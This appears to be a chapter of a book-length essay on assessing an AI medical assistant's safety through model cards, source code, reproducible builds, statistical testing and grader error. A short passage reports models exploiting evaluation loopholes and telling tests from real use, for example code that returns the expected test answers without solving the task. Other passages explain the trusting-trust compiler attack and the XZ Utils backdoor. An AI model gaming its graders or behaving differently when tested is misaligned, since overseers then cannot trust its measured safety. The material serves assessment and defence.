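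According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, the inspector general found that the safety assessment Boeing submitted left out key assumptions about pilots' reactions. Correcting the figure from 0.6° to 2.5° would have given the FAA a reason to ask about those assumptions, but they could still have been wrong even if the rest of the document was up to date.

The Lion Air aircraft also lacked an alert that the design included, for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack sensors. KNKT notes that Boeing intended the MAX to have this alert, as the previous 737 did. Its absence made the fault harder for pilots and maintenance staff to diagnose.

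### Model cards and behaviour specifications

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2019) proposed a short standard document for each AI model, covering its intended uses, training and evaluation data, performance on different groups of people, and any caveats. Developers of large language models now often publish much longer documents, sometimes called system cards.

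Much of a model card reports test results, and these are no stronger as evidence than the tests behind them. Suppose the card for the hospital's model gives a score of 98% on a set of medical exam questions. If the developer is honest, some version of the model got that score under the developer's settings. The hospital may use a different version, and its assistant has a system prompt and a dose check that were not part of the test. Model cards also usually omit the individual questions and answers, so readers cannot tell whether the remaining 2% were trivial slips or dangerous doses.

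A developer's disclosure of a weakness is stronger evidence that the weakness exists than silence is that it doesn't. Suppose a developer whose model handles children's doses badly would disclose this 30% of the time, and one whose model handles them well would wrongly report a problem 1% of the time. Disclosure then has a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of the weakness, while silence has a ratio of only 0.99/0.7, or about 1.4, in favour of its absence. The 30% is a guess, but many model cards are incomplete. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those that developers least often filled in.

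A behaviour specification describes how a developer wants its model to behave. OpenAI first published one, the Model Spec, in 2024, and acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow it. The February 2025 version included an instruction not to flatter users. That April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

Such a specification is still useful to an assessor. Without one, nobody can say whether a refusal to discuss a medicine is a fault or a policy, and testers have no agreed standard for marking replies. A specification also makes it harder for a developer to redefine a failure as intended behaviour afterwards. But no line of code implements its rules, so the developer has to test how far the model follows each one.

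### What reading the code adds

For the parts of a system that people programmed, source code is closer to the behaviour than a specification is. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, compare types of evidence for a requirement that the software must always produce a certain output. Testing shows that it did so in each test case. Analysis can show that it will do so for every input, if the analysts' model of the program and their assumptions about the hardware are accurate. They put manual review in a separate category. Reviewers can find mistakes, but their judgement is subjective and a second reviewer may not reproduce it.

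A small programming error shows the difference. Suppose the hospital's dose check stores each dose in hundredths of a milligram, in a variable that can hold whole numbers up to 65,535. Above that, the count starts again from zero. A dose of 700 mg is 70,000 hundredths, which the program stores as 4,464, or 44.64 mg, so the check approves it for the 12 kg child, whose limit is 120 mg. The check correctly stops 130 mg and 240 mg. It also stops 1,200 mg, which it stores as 544.64 mg. A tester who tries only some small excesses and a tenfold error will therefore find nothing wrong.

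Static analysis can find this error without test cases, by working out the range of values each variable might have to hold. A tool that does this would warn that some doses don't fit.

A proof goes further and establishes the property that the hospital cares about:

for every dose *d* (in mg) and weight *w* (in kg), if the check approves *d*, then *d* ≤ 10*w*.

The proof starts from the line that approves a dose and works backwards. The program reaches that line only if the stored dose is no greater than the stored limit, so the engineer has to show that the stored values equal the real ones. They differ for doses above 655.35 mg, so the proof fails at the point where the program is wrong. Once the programmer has corrected the variable, the proof covers every input. Testing every input would be impractical, because two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and a computer running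 a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

Manual review is better at finding code that is consistent but unwise. Suppose the dose check gets its limits from the formulary server, and the programmer made it approve every dose when the server is down so that an outage wouldn't leave nurses without answers. If the server stayed up throughout the hospital's test, none of the 2,000 questions would have exposed this. A pharmacist who can program would notice it quickly and would probably object. A proof might miss it if the engineer assumed that the server always responds.

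Proving that code is correct takes a lot of work, and engineers mostly reserve it for small, critical programs. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that about 8,700 lines of C, the core of a small operating system, behave as their specification requires. They had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code were correct. The assumption about the compiler matters because the processor runs the machine code that the compiler produces from the C.

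### From reviewed source to running program

Configuration consistency applies to code reviews too, and Hawkins and Kelly want assessors to ask whether the reviewers read the correct version. Even if the reviewers did, the executable can differ from the source.

The compiler may be faulty. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random valid programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared how the compiled versions behaved. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program. Machine-learning services also depend on compilers, and a compiler fault was one cause of the degraded answers that Anthropic's Claude models gave in 2025.

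In *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree in safety related applications*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome include compilers in the software whose quality a safety case cannot assume. Their example is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises factories on handling explosive dusts. The main evidence for the C++ compiler used to build it was that many people used the compiler and that its supplier had a good record. The safety case therefore listed faulty compiled code as a hazard. The defences against this hazard were static analysis, acceptance tests and statistical tests with a failure target of 1 in 1,000 consultations. The tests run the compiled program, so they can catch compiler faults that reading the source code would not reveal.

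Build settings can also change what a correct compiler produces. C programmers often write assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false, and a common setting for release builds removes them all. If the dose check's last safeguard is an assertion, it may be present in the source and the test build but missing from the software used on the wards.

Optimisation can also remove safeguards in less obvious ways. In 2009, security researchers drew attention to a Linux network driver that used a pointer (a memory address) before checking that it was not empty. The C language allows compilers to assume that a program never uses an empty pointer, so the GCC compiler treated the check as redundant and deleted it. Without the check, attackers could take control of the machine. The kernel's developers corrected the driver and added a build setting that stops GCC from deleting such checks.

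Nuclear regulators have a similar problem with programmable chips. Developers describe the circuit in a special language, and tools convert the description first into a list of components and connections, then into a layout for the chip, and finally into a stream of bits that configures it. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software writes in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) that the last conversion is hard to verify because it uses proprietary information that developers normally cannot see. The task force recommends that developers switch off optimisation and expects them to rely more on testing the finished chip.

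### Thompson's compiler and the XZ Utils backdoor

In these cases nobody was trying to deceive the reviewers. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how someone could do so. An attacker first changes the source of a compiler so that it inserts a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this, so the attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source. The attacker compiles this version, installs the executable and then restores the original source.

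The source code of both the compiler and the login program is now clean. But when a suspicious engineer recompiles the compiler, they have to use the existing executable, which puts both changes into the new executable. The new compiler then puts the password into the login program. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking the source will protect people from untrusted code, and that the same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, down to a processor's microcode.

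David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling as a defence against Thompson's attack. The engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting executable will probably differ from the suspect one, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave the same way. The engineer then uses this executable to compile the same source. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always gives the same output for the same input, this second result should be identical, bit for bit, to what the suspect compiler produces from its own source. Thompson's attack would make them differ, unless the second compiler contained the same attack. Matching results show only that the executable corresponds to the source, which may still have faults.

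A real attack in 2024 was simpler and came close to succeeding. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed for over two years to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, and had become one of its maintainers. In February and March that year, this person published two releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, with a hidden backdoor.

The malicious program was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, but nothing in the library's C source would run it. Jia Tan added a modified build script to the downloadable release files but not to the repository. When a Linux distribution built its package from those files, the script extracted the hidden program and linked it into the compression library. On some distributions, the SSH server, which handles remote logins, loads this library indirectly, so the attacker could have run commands on those machines without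 logging in.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that SSH logins on his machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached development and testing versions of several distributions, but few of the stable versions that most organisations run. The delay appeared only when the software was running, and a review of the repository would have been unlikely to find the backdoor.

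### Reproducible builds and signed records

One remedy is to let other people repeat the build. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same executable, bit for bit. Many builds vary for harmless reasons, such as the compiler inserting the current time or the build processing files in whatever order the disk returns them. Once developers have removed such differences, several organisations can build the program separately and compare cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the file changes. If an attacker tampers with one organisation's build machine, the executable it produces won't match the others.

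Comparing builds would not have caught the XZ backdoor if everyone had built from the release files, because every build would have contained it. Someone would have had to build from the repository as well and investigate the mismatch. Even then, the mismatch might not have looked suspicious, because release files for projects of this kind normally include generated scripts that the repository lacks.

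Another remedy is a signed build record. The build service records the source version, tools and settings it used, along with the hash of the executable, and signs the record digitally. The hospital could then confirm that the dose check on its server was built from the version its reviewers read, with the assertions left in. This is much better evidence than a programmer's recollection, and easier to obtain than a fully reproducible build.

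The signature on a build record shows only that whoever controls the key issued the record. In the attack on the American company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, intruders altered the source code of its network management software during the build, and the company unknowingly signed the result. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. A build record from the same compromised machines could also have been false. Independent rebuilding is a better defence against that, so it works well alongside signed build records.

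Neither method shows that the source is safe. They also cover only the executable, and an operator can start the right executable with the wrong configuration. The assistant has a further gap, because no compiler produced its weights. The developer can sign a hash of the weights file, which helps to show that two copies are the same. Showing that the file came from particular training data would require repeating the training, which can be extremely expensive, and small differences in arithmetic usually lead to different weights. Users who reach a model only over the internet cannot hash the file, though researchers are developing remote checks.

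### The recommendation code from Twitter and X

In March 2023 Twitter published much of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed. The program collected about 1,500 candidate posts for a user, and a neural network with about 48 million weights estimated how likely the user was to respond to each one in ten different ways. It then calculated a score:

score = Σ *m*ₐ × P(*a* | user, post; *w*)

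Here *a* is an action such as a like or a reply, *m*ₐ is a fixed multiplier for that action, and *w* stands for the network's weights. Twitter published the multipliers then in use, including 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report, but withheld the weights and the training data.

The effect of leaving them out is easy to see with two imaginary posts, ignoring the other seven actions:

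| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0.185 |
| B, if 1 user in 2,000 reports it | 5% | 3% | 0.05% | 0.246 |
| B, if 1 user in 1,000 reports it | 5% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.061 |

The same code ranks post B above post A in one case and well below it in the other. The order depends on a tiny difference in a probability that the network calculates from weights nobody outside the company had. Reading the code therefore could not show whether Twitter promoted angry posts.

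Readers also could not conclude much from what was missing from the code. In February 2023 the newsletter *Platformer* had reported that Twitter's engineers were boosting Elon Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. No such boost appeared in the code published six weeks later. The company might have removed it by then, or kept it in code it did not publish. Readers did find labels that marked whether a post's author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter said these were only for collecting statistics, and deleted them.

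The public copy then barely changed for about two years, until the company, by then called X, updated it in September 2025. In the meantime, people studying it could not tell how much of it was still in use. This is the same problem as with the 737 MAX safety assessment, except that no regulator had required X to keep the published version up to date.

In January 2026 X published the code of a new system that uses a network derived from Grok, the language model made by its sister company xAI. The network predicts users' actions from their past behaviour and does most of what hand-written rules used to do. The program still multiplies each predicted probability by a constant, but X left out the file with the constants, citing security, and also left out the trained weights of the network that ran the service. Without the constants, readers cannot work out a score from assumed probabilities,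 as they could with the 2023 code (see the table). The newer code also explains less of the system's behaviour, because more of that behaviour now depends on the weights.

### The case for access

Access to code is still useful. The 2023 release showed that a reply that the post's author responded to counted 150 times as much as a like, which outsiders would have had great difficulty measuring from the feed. With access to the assistant's code, the hospital's assessors could likewise read the parts of the system that people wrote and learn what happens when the formulary server is down, whether any request can bypass the dose check, and what the service does with patients' details.

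Bishop and colleagues suggest that source code analysis may be essential where the safety requirements are strictest. The nuclear regulators' task force calls access to source code and development documents a key problem in assessing software that a supplier has already written. Suppliers are understandably reluctant to show their code to every customer, but the task force suggests that a supplier may be willing to show it once to an independent certifier, whose findings many customers could use. It warns that the certificate loses much of its value if the customer runs a different version, and that customers need to see enough of the assessment to judge it for themselves. This arrangement also avoids the strongest objection to open release, which is that published details would help attackers.

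For a learned system, the most useful access is often the ability to run it. An auditor who has the weights, code and settings can put millions of questions to a fixed version and repeat any result that looks odd. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors should be able to examine a model's internal calculations, retrain it slightly to look for hidden abilities, and see the developer's documentation, code and data.

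Outsiders can also learn a good deal without the code. In February 2023, before Twitter published its code, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what several hundred users saw in their ranked feeds with what they would have seen in chronological order. They found that the ranking amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which could not be determined from the published code. Their finding applied to those users in that month, and the company could change the ranking the next day.

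The European Commission asked for a combination of these in January 2025, during its investigation of X under the EU's Digital Services Act. It requested internal documents about X's recommendation system and recent changes to it, and access to some technical interfaces so that officials could examine for themselves how posts spread. It also ordered X to preserve its records of any further changes until the end of the year.

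## What a passed test shows

An auditor who can run a system can observe its behaviour directly instead of inferring it from documents or code. But when the hospital's assistant passes a test question, the hospital learns only that one version of the assistant, given one input in one environment, produced an output judged acceptable by one method. A change to any of these, even to the hardware or the sampling settings, could turn a pass into a failure.

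The hospital has 2,000 such facts and wants to know about questions nobody has asked yet. What it can conclude depends on how the testers chose the 2,000.

### Looking for faults and estimating a failure rate

Testers looking for faults choose inputs they expect to cause trouble. For the assistant, these might be questions that leave out the child's weight, misspell a medicine or ask for the dose in spoonfuls. Testers estimating a failure rate instead draw inputs at random from the operational profile, so that each kind of question is as common in the test as on the wards. The developers of DUST-EXPERT, the program that advises on explosive dusts, did both kinds of testing. Bishop and colleagues describe directed tests that ran all of its Prolog code, and separate statistical tests against the failure target.

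If questions of type *i* make up a share *q*ᵢ of live use and fail with probability *f*ᵢ, the failure rate in service is

*p* = Σ *q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

In the earlier example, 5% of live questions gave no weight and the assistant got 2% of those wrong, so *p* was 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. A tester who suspects that missing weights are dangerous might use such questions for half of the test. The assistant would then get about 1% of the test questions wrong, ten times the live rate.

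The tester's choice is still good for finding the fault. Someone who asks only questions that omit the weight will see an excessive dose after 50 attempts on average, while someone sampling from the operational profile will need 1,000. The tester can also recover the live rate, but only by choosing at random within each type of question and then weighting the results by the *q*ᵢ, which still requires the operational profile. Red-teaming, in which people try to make an AI model misbehave, is mostly a search for faults. A success proves that the misbehaviour is possible, but neither successes nor failures show how often it will happen in ordinary use.

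### How many passes support a claim

Suppose the testers draw *n* questions independently from the operational profile and the assistant passes them all. If its failure probability is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital wants a test that an assistant this bad would probably fail. For a confidence level *C*, it therefore requires

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, gives

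*n* ≈ ln(1/(1 − *C*)) / *p*

The numerator is about 3 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

| Claimed limit on the failure probability | Passes for 95% confidence | Passes for 99% confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 461,000 |

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software says it takes around 50,000 tests to show, with 99% confidence, a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000. It calls for extreme caution about any claim that a single software-based system fails less often than that.

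Even if the questions had been representative, the hospital's 2,000 passes would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 670, at 95% confidence. An assistant that breaks the dose limit once in 1,000 replies would pass such a test about 14% of the time. If staff ask 500 questions a day, a failure rate of 1 in 670 means about five replies a week that break the dose limit.

The 95% means that an assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 670 would pass the whole test only 5% of the time. It does not mean that this assistant has a 95% probability of failing less often than that, because that probability also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test.

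Some common statistics for AI evaluations are uninformative when a model passes every question. The standard error is often calculated as √(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n*), where *x* is the observed failure rate and *n* is the number of questions. With no failures, this gives zero whether the model passed 20 questions or 20,000. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova, 2025) shows that such methods badly understate the uncertainty on small benchmarks, and recommends alternatives that work for small samples.

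To claim a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the hospital would need 30,000 questions if there were no failures, but about 47,000 if there were one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites a 1997 argument by Bev Littlewood and David Wright about what to do after fixing the fault. They argued that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again. That assumption can still be too generous, because a fix may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

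### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Some critical equipment on airliners must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with such equipment would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. To show at 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine about 340,000 years.

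Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, reach a similar result for a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. They calculate that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units. They find an exception for software that rarely has to act and can run through its inputs much faster than they arrive in service. If it receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it, the wait is only 16 days. The exception does not cover flight control systems, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

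Engineers have tried to get around this with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

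Another approach is to have several teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail in the same hour only about three times in ten billion hours. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. If two of the three versions in the example fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 300. The nuclear regulators do not accept a claim of high reliability that relies on combining several low-reliability systems.

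Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple rule for someone with no prior opinion about the software. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The odds are therefore even that it will last as long again. After 1,000 hours, the probability of another million is about 0.1%.

Standards do not yet fully reflect this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level. But a later part of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with these techniques.

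In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini object that many people had wrongly credited them with a universal limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The number of tests an organisation can run depends on the system and the budget. By 2011, faster computers had also made very long simulated tests possible. As the number of tests grew, doubts about the test equipment and the test oracle, which decides whether an output is correct, became more important.

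Littlewood and Strigini also describe two groups who object to calculations like theirs. Some practitioners think calculating probabilities for design faults is infeasible and that trying encourages self-delusion. Others say that because nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, regulators were right to certify software by its development process. Littlewood and Strigini reply that each group must still argue that its preferred practices make accidents rarer, which is a claim about probability.

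### Combining tests with prior evidence

Regulators approve airliners after far less than a billion hours of testing, so they must also rely on other evidence. An assessor can use Bayesian inference to combine that evidence with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, an estimate of how likely each possible failure probability is before the test, and then updates it with the results.

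The difficulty is choosing the prior. A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, assigns a 99% probability to the software failing on more than one demand in a hundred. More favourable priors can be just as hard to defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and four colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor makes only a few statements that the evidence can support. The calculation then uses whichever prior fits those statements and gives the least favourable answer.

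Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example in which an assessor is 75% confident, before testing, that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000. The requirement is only 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the whole 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. After *n* independent passes, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the requirement is

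0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ / (0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.9999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after about 20,500 passes and 99% after about 39,000, so the prior evidence saves thousands of tests. But an assessor who began at 50% would need about 33,000 passes to reach 95%, and one who began at 10% would need about 57,000.

Rushby uses a related method to explain how aircraft certification can work. If assessors are 90% sure that the software has no faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail. To guard against the 10% chance that it does have faults, they need a failure-free record about a tenth as long as the period they want to predict. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while the aircraft of one type may make 100 million or more. But the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, and the record from those months then supports the next six months of a larger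 one. The first step of this argument isn't available for a language model, because nobody could credibly be 90% sure that it has no faults.

Critics ask where figures like 75% come from. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that someone who tests software for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that its median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed that before the test. Rushby thinks it may be difficult to justify a full prior distribution to a certifier, which is one reason for using the worst case.

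Salako and Muhammad show how much the details of a prior can matter. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to a few broad ranges of failure rate, and used the least favourable prior consistent with them. The same confidence then required between 39,000 and 47,000 demands without a failure, depending on the ranges. Most of the support for the smaller number had come from the prior's shape within those ranges, about which an assessor may have no evidence. They concede that nobody has settled the best way to turn varied evidence into even these limited statements, and that claims of ultra-high reliability will need priors that strongly influence the result.

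The calculation is still useful because it shows when the conclusion depends more on the prior than on the test results. In that case, the hospital should ask what evidence supports the prior before it pays for more tests.

### Repeated questions and independence

All these calculations assume that the inputs represent live use, the tests are independent, the judge detects every failure, and the system stays the same. Running 46,000 tests is easy with language models, since a computer can ask the questions and another model can mark the replies. The result therefore often depends more on whether the assumptions hold than on the number of tests.

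Random sampling does not in itself make tests dependent. If the testers draw a new question each time and use the live sampling settings, *p* is simply the average failure probability over both questions and replies. The trouble begins when they ask the same question repeatedly. Suppose the hospital asks each of its 2,000 questions ten times and the assistant passes all 20,000. Treated as independent, these passes would support a limit of about 1 in 6,700 at 95% confidence. But an assistant that understands a question will usually get it right every time. If the results for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 20,000 replies are worth roughly

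20,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 3,600

independent ones, which support only about 1 in 1,200. If the ten results always agree, they are worth no more than one.

Paraphrases of one template and multiple questions about one passage cause the same problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) found that accounting for such clusters can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as discarding eight-ninths of the questions.

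Repetition can also help find questions that usually get a safe answer but occasionally don't. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful response. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample grew predictably with the number of queries, and used this trend to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries. This method is more informative than a simple count of passes, but like the reliability growth models, it depends on a trend continuing. It also assumes that live queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

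A long run of passes can become less reassuring if the assessor doubts that the test results are independent. In Salako and Zhao's example, confidence rises at first but eventually falls if the assessor began with any suspicion that the results were positively correlated. An unreliable system may be passing because the tests are all easy or because the oracle misses failures, and thousands of passes without a failure start to look like evidence of this. If the system might have no faults, confidence levels off instead. For an assessor who starts out 70% sure that there are no faults and 10% sure that the results are positively correlated, confidence never has to rise above about 87.5%. In some cases, a few isolated failures would justify more confidence than none, because they would show that the test can detect a failure.

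### Errors by the grader

Suppose the hospital has a second language model mark the replies, and this grader detects a fraction *s* of the excessive doses. A run of passes then limits the rate of *detected* failures, so the formula becomes

*p* ≤ ln(1/(1 − *C*)) / (*ns*)

With 2,000 passes and a grader that catches 80% of excessive doses, the supported limit at 95% confidence worsens from 1 in 670 to about 1 in 530. The loss is modest, but the calculation assumes that every excessive dose has the same 80% chance of detection. If the grader never recognises a dose in spoonfuls, even a million more tests would reveal nothing about that kind of error. The grader may also misinterpret the same things as the assistant, especially if the same company trained both.

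To measure *s*, the hospital could hide 50 replies with known excessive doses among the others. If the grader catches all 50, the hospital can be 95% confident that the grader detects at least 94% of doses like these. Real errors may be harder to recognise than the ones a pharmacist invents.

False alarms cause a different problem. If the grader wrongly flags a fraction *f* of acceptable replies, the true failure rate is

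*p* = (flagged fraction − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose *s* is 80% and the grader flags 24 of the 2,000 replies, or 1.2%. If *f* is 1%, the estimated failure rate is about 1 in 400. If *f* is 0.8%, it is about 1 in 200, and if *f* is 1.2%, it is zero. An error of 0.2 percentage points in *f* therefore makes the estimate almost useless. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Chungpa Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a correction of this kind and widens the error bars to allow for uncertainty about *s* and *f*. When failures are rare, it is better to have a pharmacist read all 24 flagged replies and a random sample of the others, to look for errors the grader missed.

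Rushby's experiments with a Bayesian belief net, a diagram of how uncertain facts depend on one another, suggest that this matters for ordinary software too. In his example, the assessor is unsure whether the system, its specification and the test oracle are correct. Changing the proportion of successful tests affected the estimate for the system only slightly, and affected the estimate for the oracle more.

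Capable models can also find weaknesses in a grader even when nobody intended them to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to distinguish tests from real use. For example, a coding model might write a program that returns the answers the tests expect without solving the problem. The grader would apply its rule correctly, and the log would record a pass.

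### Updates to the system

Strictly speaking, an update to the assistant resets the count of passes to zero. Engineers can sometimes show that a small edit to ordinary code leaves most of the program unaffected, but retraining can change every weight, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which earlier results still hold. Frequent updates can keep even ordinary software from building up a good record. Bishop and colleagues cite a theory in which a program's mean time to failure grows at least in proportion to its use, as long as its developers only fix faults. Each release with new functions brings new faults that have had little chance to show up in use, so a product that keeps changing may never become more reliable.

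The hospital can rerun an automated test after every update with little effort. But if the developers see which questions the assistant failed and adjust it until it passes, they have started to fit it to the test. After ten rounds of this, 2,000 passes are much weaker evidence than 2,000 passes on questions the developers had never seen.

### Wording and contaminated benchmarks

To be representative, the hospital's test questions must also be worded the way staff will type them. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) found that changing details such as spacing and punctuation could shift one model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Newer models may be less sensitive, but the hospital cannot assume that its own is. If pharmacists write the test questions in full sentences and nurses type in abbreviations, the test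 can cover every medicine in the right proportions and still not represent what nurses will enter.

The nuclear regulators' task force notes that realistic test data may require software that simulates faults in the plant, and that engineers must validate this software too. Similarly, developers who use one language model to play the users when testing another need to compare the simulated messages with real ones. Even a good match can become out of date if people start using the service differently.

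Benchmark contamination is harder to detect. Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, which often includes published test questions and their answers, so a model may pass by remembering the answers. If half of the hospital's 2,000 questions came from a public exam that the model had memorised, only the other 1,000 passes would be informative, and they would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 330 at 95% confidence. The hospital usually cannot tell which questions the model memorised, since the developer may not publish the training data.

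SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, had both contamination and faulty grading. It asks models to fix real bugs in public software and judges each fix by running tests. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. In about 60% of them, the tests rejected working solutions. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for some of the tasks, which indicated that it had seen them in training. The faulty tests lowered models' scores and the contamination raised them, so the errors may partly have cancelled out, but nobody could tell from the scores by how much.

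New questions are the best protection. The hospital could take a random sample of the questions nurses asked last week, after the developer had finished training the model, and keep it private. The sample would have the right mix of medicines and include the nurses' own abbreviations. But the pharmacists would have to work out the correct dose for each question before anyone could mark the replies.

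## Whether the deployed system is the one that was tested

Suppose the pharmacists have worked out the correct doses and the assistant has answered all the nurses' questions correctly. The hospital can apply this result to the wards only if the service there runs the version and settings that the testers used. Checking this may take a minute for one program on one computer, but it is much harder when a service runs on thousands of processors and its engineers keep changing the software.

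### A separate objective in air traffic control

SW 01, the British rules for air traffic software, sets five objectives. One is configuration consistency, which requires a provider to show that its test results apply to the equipment it operates, even if the software passed every test. The other four are that the safety requirements are valid, that the software satisfies them, that engineers can trace each requirement through the design, and that other functions do not interfere with them.

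EUROCONTROL's *ESARR 6 Software in ATM Systems* (2003), a set of safety requirements for European air traffic control, requires all assurance to come from a known executable, a known range of configuration data, and a known set of products and descriptions used to make that executable. Configuration data adapts a general program to a particular place, for example with the positions of airways and airports. If a provider tests the right program with another region's airways, it has tested a different configuration. The requirement applies at all times, including during "hot swapping", when engineers replace software while the system is running. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATM/ANS.OR* (2019) repeats the three-part list almost word for word.

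The Civil Aviation Authority gives providers a template for the argument, with a main claim and three subclaims:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| All safety arguments and evidence are valid for the operational equipment | A statement of the equipment's exact build, and the three subclaims below |
| The evidence is uniquely identified | Procedures that give each document and piece of equipment its own reference |
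| The safety arguments relate to the operational equipment | Records showing that someone adapted the template to this equipment, and that others reviewed and approved the result |
| The evidence relates to the operational equipment | An argument that the provider must write itself |

The last subclaim is the hardest, and the template has no standard wording for it. If a test used another version, the provider has to explain why the result still holds. The Authority exempts evidence that can never exactly match the current version, such as the supplier's experience or service with an earlier release, because the points tables already discount it.

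A provider that installs several units has to show that the units have identical hardware and software, or gather separate evidence for each. The Authority warns that off-the-shelf units with the same part number quite often contain different software versions or components.

A build statement for the hospital's assistant would need to cover the weights and their numerical precision, the inference software and its compiler, the type of processor, the routing of requests, the sampling settings, the system prompt and the dose check. The hospital controls the last two. If it rents the model over the internet, it may be unable to find out the rest, and two consecutive requests may go to machines with different builds.

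### Knight Capital's eighth server

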